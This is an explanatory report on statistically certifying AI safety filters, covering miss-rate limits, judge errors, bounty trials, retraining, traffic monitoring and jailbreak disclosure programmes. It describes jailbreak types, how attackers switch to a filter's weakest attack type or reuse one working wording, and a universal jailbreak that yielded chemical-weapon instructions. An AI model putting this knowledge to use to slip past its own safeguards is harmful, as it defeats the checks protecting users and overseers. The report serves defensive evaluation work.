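A challenge set is one part of a larger assessment, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides into five steps. The institute also provides a template of questions for developers.

| Step in the institute's process | What the challenge set contributes | What the developer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | A list of ways to fail, which makes a requirement testable | Which attackers to consider, and the assumptions about them |
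| Describe the planned safeguards | A check that each way of failing has a safeguard | Measures other than filters, such as restricting who gets access |
| Document the evidence | Miss rates, controls and response curves | Evidence from outside testers or reviewers |
| Plan regular reassessment | A fixed set to rerun | A schedule and a way to learn about new attacks |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | A separate result for each weakness | A justification that the requirements are met |

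The institute's process also covers safeguards that keep malicious users away from the system and safeguards that maintain protection over time. It makes the developer state the requirement before seeing the miss rates. A developer who sees them first will be tempted to accept whatever the filter achieved.

The challenge-set plan is more specific than the institute about what evidence to provide. The institute accepts red teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, but a developer could provide all three without ever testing long documents, for example. Listing the ways a filter can fail makes it easier to see which ones haven't been tested.

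*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which builds on the institute's five steps, notes that developers lack a systematic way to turn such test results into estimates of risk. Separate miss rates help because a developer can multiply each one by the expected number of attempts, then check how the total would change if attackers moved to the filter's weakest point.

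## Stating what a passed test certifies

A filter that blocks every attempt in a test may still miss later ones. A filter that misses 1 attempt in 500 will block 100 in a row 82% of the time. A passed test can therefore certify only an upper limit on the miss rate, and that limit depends mainly on the number of independent attempts.

### From a clean run to an upper limit

If a filter misses each attempt independently with probability p, it blocks n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the p that makes a clean run 5% likely:

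(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a filter blocks all 299 attempts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 1%. With 2,995 attempts, all blocked, the limit is 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The 95% describes the test, not the filter. A filter that misses more than 1% of attempts would pass a 299-attempt test less than 5% of the time.

A filter can also pass with a few misses if the test is longer.

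| Misses allowed | Attempts needed to support 1% | Attempts needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | About 7,750 |

The tester has to choose the row before starting. If a tester plans 299 attempts, sees one miss, and extends the run to 473, the filter gets two chances to pass. A filter with a miss rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

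Testing several attack types raises a similar problem. If the certificate requires the filter to pass on all ten types, 299 attempts of each are enough, because a filter that is over the limit on any type has at most a 5% chance of passing that type's test. But if the developer certifies only the types that passed, a filter just over the limit on all ten has about a 40% chance of being wrongly certified on at least one. Using 528 attempts per type lowers that chance to 5%.

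The limit applies to the attack type the tester sampled and to any type it dominates. If other types could have up to three times the sampled type's miss rate, the tester needs about 900 sampled attacks blocked in a row to support a 1% limit for them.

Public test sets are too small to set strict limits on a filter's failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A run with no failures on that set gives an upper limit of 0.14%, or about 1 in 700.

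### What counts as one attempt

The formula assumes independent attempts, and a challenge set usually contains fewer of these than it has prompts. Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests in ten variants each, and the filter blocks all 300. If the variants were independent, the limit on the miss rate would be 1%. If all ten variants of a request always pass or fail together, the tester has made only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is 9.5%. For cases in between, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary from one request to another. With a correlation of 0.3 between variants, the model gives a limit of about 2.3%.

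The unit counted also has to match the claim. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per answer, because answers are what they receive.

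When people attack a filter adaptively, each attempt builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a new campaign has at most a 5% chance of success, a developer would need 59 separate campaigns that all failed.

How much a failed campaign shows about a filter depends on who ran it. Suppose a team would break a weak filter in 90% of campaigns and an adequate one in 10%. If the developer starts with even odds that the filter is weak, one failed campaign lowers that chance to 10%. If the team would instead break an adequate filter in 85% of campaigns, the same failure lowers the chance only to 40%. The developer can estimate how often the team breaks weak filters by having it attack a filter with known weaknesses. Estimating how often it breaks adequate ones is harder, because that requires a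 filter already known to be adequate.

### One vulnerability against thirteen

In the bounty trials described earlier, testers found 1 high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production-grade filter and 13 in 695,000 on the separate input and output classifiers. These are rates of 0.005 and 0.019 per thousand attempts, which suggests the newer system is almost four times as hard to break.

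Chance could explain the difference. Treating attempts as independent, the 95% upper limit for the production-grade filter is 0.024 per thousand, which is above the estimate for the older system. A direct comparison starts from the 14 vulnerabilities found in total. The production-grade filter received 22% of the attempts, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, it should have had about three of the 14. The probability of one or none is

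0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

At 95% confidence, the data can't rule out that the newer filter is up to 1.5 times as easy to break. This result depends heavily on one vulnerability. If testers hadn't found it, the probability would have been 0.04, and many readers would have called the improvement significant.

Pooling the three later systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the probability falls to about 0.045. This is some evidence that the later designs are better as a group, though the pooled figure combines three different filters and two sets of bounty terms.

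Before testing the two-stage and production-grade filters, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading checklists for practice, and stopped counting attempts against a fixed allowance of credits. They also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material probably made testers more efficient. Removing the allowance may have encouraged them to make more attempts per idea, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt, and the smaller rewards may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that answered only six questions. Nobody can tell from the counts which effect was larger. The whole-exchange filter was tested before these changes, with 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and comparing it with the separate classifiers gives a probability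 of about 0.25.

The attempts weren't independent either, because testers refined their own ideas and some presumably sent thousands of messages. If 100 people had each run one campaign against the production-grade filter and one had succeeded, the upper limit would be a 4.7% chance of success per campaign. That is much less impressive than 0.024 per thousand, even though both are based on one success.

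Neither count is a miss rate, because a high-risk vulnerability is a whole strategy and an attempt is a single message. The filter may have missed many messages that never became part of such a strategy, so reading "1 in 198,000" as a 5-log reduction would be a mistake.

### Why spores allow extrapolation and filters don't

A manufacturer can certify that a sterilized product has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a surviving microbe without testing millions of products. In the half-cycle method, technicians measure only about half of the twelve log reductions (tenfold drops in the number of surviving microbes) and calculate the rest. According to the German article *Exponentielle Keiminaktivierung*, growth-or-no-growth results extend the measured part by one or two log reductions, depending on how many indicators the technicians use.

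The extrapolation is reasonable because the measured part of the curve is straight over a wide range. It should stay straight beyond that range because, under steady conditions, each surviving spore has about the same chance of dying in the next minute. In *Using nitric oxide (NO) for gas sterilization at room temperature*, He, Osborne and Frost (2026) followed the usual procedure for a new sterilant made by their employer. They counted surviving spores every two hours, with at least three samples each time, and took the D-value from the slope of the line. They used the survivor formula to calculate the exposure needed for a one-in-a-million chance of a survivor.

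The standard check that a survivor curve is straight is lenient. In an invented example, a million spores have a D-value of one minute, except for 100 in cracks that the sterilant can't reach.

| Minutes | Survivors | Log of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 100,100 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10,100 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.0 |

A straight line fits these points with a coefficient of determination of 0.97, well above the required 0.8. By the formula, the chance of a survivor after 14.6 minutes would be one in a million, yet 100 spores would still be alive. Real curves sometimes have such tails. *Synergistic Interactions among Vacuum, Solar Heating, and UV Irradiation Enhance the Lethality*, a study of spores under space conditions, found a few survivors after long exposure to strong ultraviolet light in a vacuum. Surface defects or other spores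 probably shaded them. Heat generally leaves no such tail, so extrapolation is safer for steam than for ultraviolet light.

Nobody has established a comparable curve for safety filters. Another minute of steam can kill spores that survived the previous one, but running the same classifier on the same text again normally produces the same score. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks, but it doesn't stop requests that the filter scores as completely harmless, which are like the spores in the cracks. Suppose 0.5% of attempts are of this kind, and each step down in the threshold stops 90% of the others that still get through. The first step might reduce the miss rate from 10.5% to 1.5%, a sevenfold improvement. If the next two steps each gave the same improvement, the miss rate would fall to 0.03%, but the true figure would be 0.51%.

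A filter's certificate must claim no more than the tests measured. Showing directly that a filter misses at most one attempt in a million would take about three million attempts with no misses. Software could send that many, but if it generated them from a few hundred templates, they would count as far fewer independent attempts.

### Errors by the judge

A tester can count an input filter's misses directly, because every request in the challenge set is known to be harmful. An output filter's miss rate and an attack success rate also depend on the judge.

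Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the resulting error. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of harmful answers flagged) × a + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − a)

They give an example of two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both.

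| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| Second system | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The second system looks considerably less safe, although only the judge's errors differ. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

When attacks rarely succeed, false positives can make up most of the measured success rate. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or 5.75%. False negatives are more dangerous for a certificate because they can let a filter pass despite successful attacks. If the judge flags only half of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, 299 answers without a flag support an upper limit of 2% on the true rate, instead of the 1%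 they would support with a perfect judge. If it flags 80% of harmful answers, the tester needs 373 answers without a flag to support a limit of 1%.

#### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how accurately automated judges rate the output of real attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods, including simply asking, on four open models. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 labeled answers harmful and the rest harmless. A judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 as harmful, so it was right only 22% of the time on this sample.

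The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average these did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold didn't fix this. On one model's answers, for example, JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Agreement among judges didn't guarantee a correct verdict either, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

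A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that make many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 299 such answers. In one comparison in the audit, an attack that keeps resampling slightly altered prompts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

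The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The audit left out those it had passed as harmless, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so it concentrated on difficult cases. Leaving them out also means the audit can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, which is what someone certifying a filter most needs to know. The labels also measured willingness to comply, so an answer with useless instructions could still count as harmful.

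#### Correcting the measured rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend checking the judge against human labels and then reversing the error:

corrected rate = (measured rate − share of harmless answers flagged) / (share of harmful answers flagged − share of harmless answers flagged)

In the example with a measured rate of 5.75%, this gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), which is the true 1%. But when the true rate is low, the correction is very sensitive to the share of harmless answers the judge flags. If that share is actually 4%, the corrected rate is 2.3%, and if it is 6%, the result is below zero. Estimating the share to within one percentage point takes about 1,900 human labels on harmless answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely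 better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

When a filter seems to miss very little, a simpler method is to have people read every answer the judge flagged, which removes the false positives, and a random sample of the answers it passed. The formula for clean runs applies to that sample too. If the judge passes 10,000 answers and people find nothing harmful in a random 299 of them, up to 100 of the 10,000 (1%) could still be harmful. The tester can't certify a rate of 0.1% or lower from that sample, however many answers the judge has graded.

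### Where the result enters a safety case

A limit on the miss rate doesn't say whether a product is safe enough, since a small share of a large number of attacks can still be many successes. Developers can make the wider argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, works through one for an imaginary AI assistant. Its top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

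- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- With the safeguards in place and the developer's procedures followed, that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Test results support the second claim. The developer has to show that the tests are conservative: the harmful requests represent what novices would ask, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, the testers are more skilled than real novices, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

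When there are too many routes to harm to test them all, the researchers suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, for instance because they closely resemble harmless work. If users can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This hardest-case argument applies the dominance premise to topics instead of attack types, and the researchers say it needs support from experiments or expert judgement. Experiments would be better, because the order of difficulty has often changed between filters. In the worked example, only expert assessment supports the claim that the requests are representative.

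#### From test results to risk

The safety case measures safeguards by how long it takes to get around them. Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent, and a model of attackers' persistence converts the time the safeguards add into risk. In a hypothetical example, a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days in total.

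| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 20 | 60 |
| Novices who persist that long, out of 100 a year | 30 | 5 |
| Successes, if one in ten of those succeeds | 3 | 0.5 |

The developer then subtracts the successes that would have happened without any AI model. The remainder is the risk that the assistant adds.

For this calculation, the developer needs to know both how often the filter misses and how often an attacker can reuse a successful strategy. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts and each attempt takes five minutes. One answer then takes about eight hours on average, and 100 answers take over 800 hours if the attacker has to start afresh each time. But if the first success reveals a strategy that works on every question, all 100 answers take little more than the first eight hours.

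### Wording the certificate

A sound certificate names the filter version, the threshold, the attack type and the number of attempts, and separates what the tester measured from what the tester inferred. For example:

> We sent the deployed product 299 different harmful requests about chemical weapons, each a single English message reworded to look harmless. Without the filter, the model gave harmful answers to all 299. Input filter version 4.1, at threshold 40, blocked all 299. If the attempts were independent, its miss rate for this attack type is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Three earlier versions of the filter missed role-play requests less often than reworded ones, so we expect the 1% limit to hold for role-play too, but we have not tested this on version 4.1. We make no claim about other attack types, other languages or multi-turn conversations. At the same threshold, the filter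 blocked 60 of 20,000 ordinary requests.

An overclaiming certificate for the same test might read:

> Our filter blocked 100% of the hardest known jailbreaks. It therefore stops all weaker attacks, and the risk of a harmful answer is below one in a million.

| Overclaim | What is wrong with it | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocked 100%" | It omits the number of attempts | 299 of 299, so a miss rate of at most 1% |
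| "The hardest known jailbreaks" | The hardest type depends on the filter | One named attack type |
| "Stops all weaker attacks" | It assumes dominance without evidence | An untested expectation about role-play |
| "The risk of a harmful answer" | Risk also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the model does | A limit on the filter's miss rate |
| "Below one in a million" | It extrapolates without a measured curve | One in a hundred |

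A sound report of a bounty trial would give the number of testers and hours, the questions, the payment terms, and how many questions each successful attack answered. It would also give the rate at which the same testers broke a filter with known weaknesses. Saying that a filter with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts "stops 99.9995% of jailbreaks" would overstate the result. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the rate for the weaker filter, and notes that laboratories almost never publish it, though they often have suitable reference models.

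## When the filter is retrained or attackers adapt

A certificate describes one version of a filter and the attacks testers ran against it. Unlike microbes, attackers can read about the test, probe the filter and switch to attacks the testers left out.

### How a certificate loses value

Attackers can get more requests past a filter by switching to another attack type. Suppose a filter misses 0.5% of reworded requests and 20% of requests spread over several turns, and attackers make 950 reworded attempts and 50 multi-turn attempts a day. About 15 get through. If attackers learn which type works better and all switch to multi-turn attempts, 200 of the 1,000 get through, although neither miss rate has changed.

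Attackers can also choose particular attacks within a type. If a test shows that the filter misses at most 1% of reworded requests, that limit applies to new wordings like the ones the tester wrote. An attacker who finds one wording that works can share it, and it will keep working, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score. If half of next month's reworded requests are copies of that wording, the filter will miss about half of all reworded requests, even though the test result was correct, because the requests no longer resemble the ones tested.

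Publishing a certificate can help attackers adapt faster. The sound certificate in the previous section lists other languages and multi-turn conversations as not covered, so an attacker who read it would probably start there. Omitting that information would mislead customers and hide little, since attackers can find such gaps by trying. It's better for the developer to test the gaps before publishing, and to share details of known misses only with customers and reviewers until it has fixed them.

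### Training image classifiers on one attack

When an attack succeeds, developers usually add it to the filter's training data, which can change which attack is hardest to stop. For example, a filter might miss 20% of encoded requests, 8% of reworded ones and 6% of multi-turn ones. After it is trained on encoded requests, it might miss 1%, 7% and 9% respectively. A developer who reruns only the encoded requests will report a 1% miss rate, although multi-turn requests are now the hardest to stop. Steam sterilisation doesn't have this problem because steam can't be adjusted to kill only one strain.

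Researchers studied this kind of training on image classifiers well before safety filters were common. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an attack has altered. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on six others. They scored each classifier against each attack. A score of 100 means roughly that the classifier did as well as classifiers trained on that attack. The table shows results for training on an attack that changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount, on a scale of 0 to 255.

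| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against one attack tripled the average score on the others. Increasing the training strength from 4 to 16 raised the score on the trained attack by 17 points but lowered the average on the others by about 5. A developer who reran only the trained attack would have chosen the stronger setting, even though it did worse on the other attacks.

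The choice of training attack also mattered. Training on an attack that limits the total change to the image, instead of the change to each pixel, raised the average on the other six to 50.7. Training on both attacks together took twice as much computation and reached only 50.9. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of five attack types, found that training classifiers on strong warping of the image made them better at resisting strong warping but worse at resisting every other type.

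*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that a trade-off between resisting different attacks is sometimes unavoidable. In the paper's simplified data, each example has one strong clue to its class and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands small changes to all the clues, but one large change to the strong clue fools it. The reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the weak clues. No classifier for this data can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

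The same paper also reports results on real photographs. A classifier trained on small changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could instead shift or rotate an image, whichever worked, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on both attacks raised it to 65.7%, but an attacker who combined weaker versions of the two lowered it to 56.0%. Retesting each attack separately would have missed that last drop.

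### Training defences for language models

Some recent results for language models show much better transfer. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected parts of the model's attention mechanism instead of adding a separate filter. The researchers trained it on different kinds of harmful example.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks missed, on average | Harmless requests blocked |
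|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Machine-generated strings only | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| All three | 3.4% | 2.3% |

Plain requests alone worked almost as well as all three together, so this defence seems to have learned to recognise harmful content in forms it had not seen. But these figures are averages over attack types. If there were ten types, an average of 3.6% could mean that the defence missed 36% of one type and none of the others, so a hardest-case test needs the rate for each type.

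*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better transfer. Its detector looks for attempts to extract a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, all four families are meant to extract the system prompt, which may make an unseen family easier to detect, whereas jailbreaks that ask about many different subjects have less in common.

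The harmless prompts in that test were also drawn at random from the same collection used in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a harder test of classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It used 18 datasets and left a whole one out of training each time. Ordinary testing, which puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, gave an AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one) 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap. A new dataset differs in subject and style as well as in attack type, so the gap overstates the effect of a new attack alone. But real traffic can differ from the training data in all of these ways at once.

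Transfer also depends on which attacks the developer trains on, and the hardest attack is not necessarily the best choice. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on two or three of five jailbreak methods and tested it on the rest. The defence protected well against the other methods when it was trained on one that rewrites requests and one that puts them into code. It protected less well when it was trained on one that reverses text and one in which another model keeps revising the prompt.

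A developer can measure transfer directly by leaving out one attack type at a time, training a copy of the filter on the rest, and testing that copy on the missing type. With five types, this takes five extra training runs. The worst of the five results is a more cautious forecast for an unknown sixth type than the average, since attackers will favour whatever works.

### AdaptiveGuard

Yang and colleagues designed the filter AdaptiveGuard to keep learning after deployment by detecting prompts unlike those in its training data and learning from them. It uses GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, which they trained on about 19,000 short prompts to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

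The model converts each prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x). The filter then measures how far this list is from the average for each class c, safe or unsafe:

d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the class average and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If each prompt had only one number, d would be how many standard deviations that number is from the average. A prompt at 16, in a class with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, would be at distance 3. The filter takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt as new if that distance exceeds a cut-off. The best cut-off in tests was the distance that 99% of the training prompts fall within.

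Each flagged prompt triggers an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

#### Detection

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

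If a million requests in service include 100 jailbreaks of a new type, and the detector flags other requests at that same 3.5% rate, it will produce about 95 correct flags and 35,000 wrong ones. In the experiment, the researchers updated the filter only with jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so the wrong flags did not affect it. In service, people would have to review the flags, or the filter would learn to block harmless requests that look unusual.

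Nearly all of the ten kinds of jailbreak, which included encoding, translation, code and templates, give a prompt an unusual form. A fluent rewording looks much like an ordinary request, so the detector may well miss it. Rewording was one of the two most successful strategies in the 2025 bounty trial. The detector was also trained on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection, so its training data may have included some of the ten methods.

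#### Speed

For each kind of jailbreak, Yang and colleagues kept 50 prompts for testing and fed the rest to the filter one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took a median of four (range 4 to 44). AdaptiveGuard needed only two updates for two widely used templates, but more for encoding and translation into Zulu. It took 0.6 seconds per update, compared with 2 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard.

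Learning from a handful of examples helps when a new attack is spreading. But even if the updated filter blocks all 50 test prompts, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 5.8%, so a developer would need to test it on more prompts before certifying it.

#### Forgetting

A model that learns new examples can lose what it learned earlier. To check for this, Yang and colleagues retested the updated filters on the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful and 314 safe. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful. AdaptiveGuard's score was about 85% and varied by at most 0.4 points during the updates. When the researchers updated all its parameters instead of using LoRA, it scored 80%.

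F1 is a poor measure here because a filter that blocks everything can still score well. If harmful prompts are the class to find, such a filter scores 2 × 640 / (954 + 640), or 80.3%. The fully updated version scored almost exactly that and blocked every test jailbreak of all ten kinds, so it may have been blocking nearly everything. AdaptiveGuard could also be refusing many safe prompts despite its 85% score. If its precision and recall were both 85%, it would be blocking about 30% of them. Separate results for harmful and safe prompts would show how many safe prompts each filter blocks.

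Testing on ordinary prompts also can't show whether the filter still blocks the jailbreaks it learned to block earlier. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues updated a fresh copy of the filter for each kind of jailbreak. They then updated a single copy on all ten kinds in sequence, and it blocked 100% of each. But by their description, they tested each kind right after the updates for that kind, so the result doesn't show that the final filter still blocked the earliest ones.

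In a second run, training on each attack type stopped once the filter blocked 95% of it. In the final test, the filter scored only 86% on encoded requests and 92% on Zulu. The stopping rule may have used different prompts from the final test, or later updates may have undone some of the learning. A developer can find out by rerunning every earlier attack type after the last update.

### When to test again

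Manufacturers requalify a sterilisation process, repeating all or part of its validation, when a change could affect how well it kills microbes. Such changes include a new product, packaging or settings, a different load layout, or a repaired steriliser. Manufacturers also review the validation on a schedule, commonly once a year, because equipment wears and small changes add up.

Between validations, manufacturers count the microbes on product samples and identify any unfamiliar ones. Many set an alert level, at which staff watch more closely, and a higher action level, at which they investigate. Those who use radiation also repeat the low-dose test described earlier, often every three months, in case the microbes on the product have become more resistant.

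A filter's owner can monitor traffic in a similar way. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of conversations each week and find an average of four jailbreaks that the filter missed. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, chance alone will produce nine or more about once a year, and 12 or more about once in 20 years. Reasonable thresholds would be nine for an alert and 12 for action. The reviewers should also record the attack types, because a single attack of an unfamiliar type can matter more than a high total.

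| Change | Equivalent in sterilisation | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind the filter | New product in the load | All types on an output filter; disguised requests on any filter |
| Stricter threshold | Longer cycle | Harmless requests |
| Looser threshold | Shorter cycle | All types |
| Retrained filter | Different steriliser | All types, including those left out of training, and harmless requests |
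| New language or medium | New packaging | Hard cases in the new language or medium, and harmless requests |
| New attack type in traffic | New organism in the bioburden | The new type, alone and combined with others |
| No known change | Scheduled requalification | The fixed challenge set and a new round of adaptive attacks |

A new model doesn't change an input filter's miss rate, because the filter reads the same text as before. But misses become more dangerous if the new model can decode requests that the old one couldn't.

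A stricter threshold can't increase misses, so every limit in the old certificate still holds. But to claim a lower limit, retesting only the attack type that was hardest before is not enough, because another type may now be harder.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter, shows how a developer can make some triggers easy to spot. It states that the test covered only text, scored each prompt separately, and had weak coverage of less common languages and long documents. A customer who adds image uploads can see that the results don't cover them.

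A filter should get its fullest retest after it is retrained. After researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is for the attack the classifier was trained to stop, so it gives little evidence about other attacks. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Their judgment is more useful evidence because it was not limited to the developer's own tests.

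#### Smaller checks between full tests

Small tests at the deployed threshold are bad at detecting gradual change. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, it will miss about three in a set of 300, and a doubling to six could easily be chance. The developer can also run the set at a looser threshold, as the low-dose radiation test uses a dose that leaves some survivors. If the filter misses 20% at that threshold, a rise to 30% means 90 misses instead of 60, a difference of almost three standard errors. Such a rise is a warning sign that something has changed, but the developer still has to measure the miss rate at the deployed threshold.

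### Disclosure programmes

Some new attacks will come from people outside the company. Anthropic has acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Developers can run bug bounties and also set up disclosure programmes that let anyone report a jailbreak. Both can reveal attack types missing from the challenge set.

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer and that handling reports can take a lot of work. For example, if 1,000 reports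 arrive each month, each takes half an hour to check and 2% are valid, staff spend 500 hours to find 20 jailbreaks, or 25 hours each.

A severity scale helps staff decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels and adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
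- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest severity level, whatever its other scores. Severity can therefore fall without any change to the model or filter. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. This jailbreak could have been severe in December 2021, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

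None of the four scores is a miss rate. A low-severity report may still reveal an untested way for the filter to fail, so it can belong in the challenge set even if it needs no urgent fix. The number of reports doesn't give a miss rate either, because it depends on how many people are looking, what they are paid and whether they know where to send a report.

Many developers have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google considers disclosure programmes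 the wrong way to handle such problems, which it believes need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both find or test jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in better channels, but the exclusions are a matter of public record.

Secrecy is the hardest part to get right. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer fixes it, attackers can use it. But the bounties for chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements that can last indefinitely, even after a fix. A jailbreak that works on one company's filter may work on another's, and it's unclear whether these agreements let the finder warn the second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a time-limited embargo and an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once.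 Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 already addresses part of the problem. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.
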